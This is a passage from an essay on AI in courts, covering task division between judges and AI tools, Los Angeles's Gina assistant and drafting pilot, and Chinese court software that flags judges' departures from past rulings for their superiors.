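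The safeguards discussed so far all leave the judge and the AI working on the same task. A court could instead divide the tasks, giving AI well-defined jobs that need no judicial skill and leaving judges to do the rest without AI. Where the two contributions are hard to separate, as in drafting a ruling, the court would have to decide openly whether to give the job to a person or a machine.

This proposal starts from a suspicion that human oversight is often a compromise. People use AI for a task because it imitates human work impressively, add a reviewer because they don't trust it to work alone, and then regard the combination as safe. But a tool too unreliable to decide a case may also be too unreliable to summarize it for the judge.

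Since 2016, Los Angeles has had a tool for well-defined tasks, an online assistant called Gina that helps people pay traffic tickets, schedule court dates and sign up for traffic school. Komoda reports that it took about 240 hours to program and costs $2,500 a year to run, and that waiting times at courthouses fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. A clerk can see at once if Gina gives someone the wrong date, but a summary of a custody dispute would be much harder to check.

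The court again decides where the machine's work ends, but it loses much of the time that drafting assistants save. It also has to define the boundary precisely. When the Los Angeles pilot began, the court's chief executive said in Learned Hand's announcement that the court would limit AI to "administrative or research support". The same announcement offered judges "drafting assistance", and the pilot judges use the tool to help draft tentative rulings. An article described in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) proposes a way to identify where courts could use capable models without violating due process.

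A strict division may be unnecessary if judges learn which tasks suit a model. In the Pakistani trial, judges who took the targeted lectures used the tool more for editing and summarising and asked it fewer broad legal questions, which were more likely to produce made-up answers. A summary can still mislead, and even clerical software can determine whether someone gets a hearing. Litigants in China told the legal scholar Jiajun Luo that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unusual claims.

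### When the court's own leaders control the tool

China's courts have gone further than most in taking charge of their software, and individual judges there have lost discretion as a result. Zhang warns about the power of technology companies, but judges can also lose power to court authorities. In many courts, judges must search for similar cases before they rule, using a system that selects the cases for them. Court authorities, not the law, often define which cases count as similar (Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*). The software also flags drafts that depart from administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the departure to the court's leadership before proceeding.

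Luo concludes from fieldwork and documents that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges start with the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu, where a platform drafts whole judgments from templates, called the result "multiple-choice justice". A provincial high court described the change, with some approval, as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo gives no figures on how often judges change their decisions after an alert, so the size of the effect is unknown.

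Chinese court leaders supervised judges long before they had this software. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that junior judges would decide routine cases and report difficult ones to a presiding judge, who could pass them up to division chiefs and then to a committee. Papagianneas studied two newer platforms, one from the high court of Jiangxi province and one from a court in the city of Yibin, and argues that they give leaders a more systematic way to find cases for intervention. His evidence is mainly official reports, which show what the judiciary wants from the platforms but not how judges use them.

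Chinese officials defend supervision as a way to prevent corruption and unfair rulings, and consistency is a legitimate aim in any country. People who commit the same theft should not get very different sentences just because they had different judges. But an alert measures only how far a decision departs from past ones, so it flags a judge who has noticed a new argument just as it flags a corrupt one.

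The system can also become stricter without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose sentences for a certain theft run from 6 to 18 months, and the software flags the lowest and highest tenth. Judges move those sentences well inside the range that is not flagged, to avoid writing to their superiors. When the software is next retrained on recent cases, the lowest and highest tenths lie closer to the middle, and it flags sentences that nobody would have questioned a year earlier.

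A court elsewhere could build the same software with different rules about who sees its output. If only the judge saw the alert, she could use it to catch an oversight and ignore it when the case really was unusual. If a presiding judge could see how often each colleague rejected the tool's suggestions, some would probably reject fewer, even if they didn't have to explain themselves. A private alert would not stop a biased or corrupt judge, but an appeal can correct that judge's rulings, and an appeal court has to consider the parties' arguments and give reasons. A court leader who responds to an alert, by contrast, can change the outcome before the parties know there is anything to argue about.
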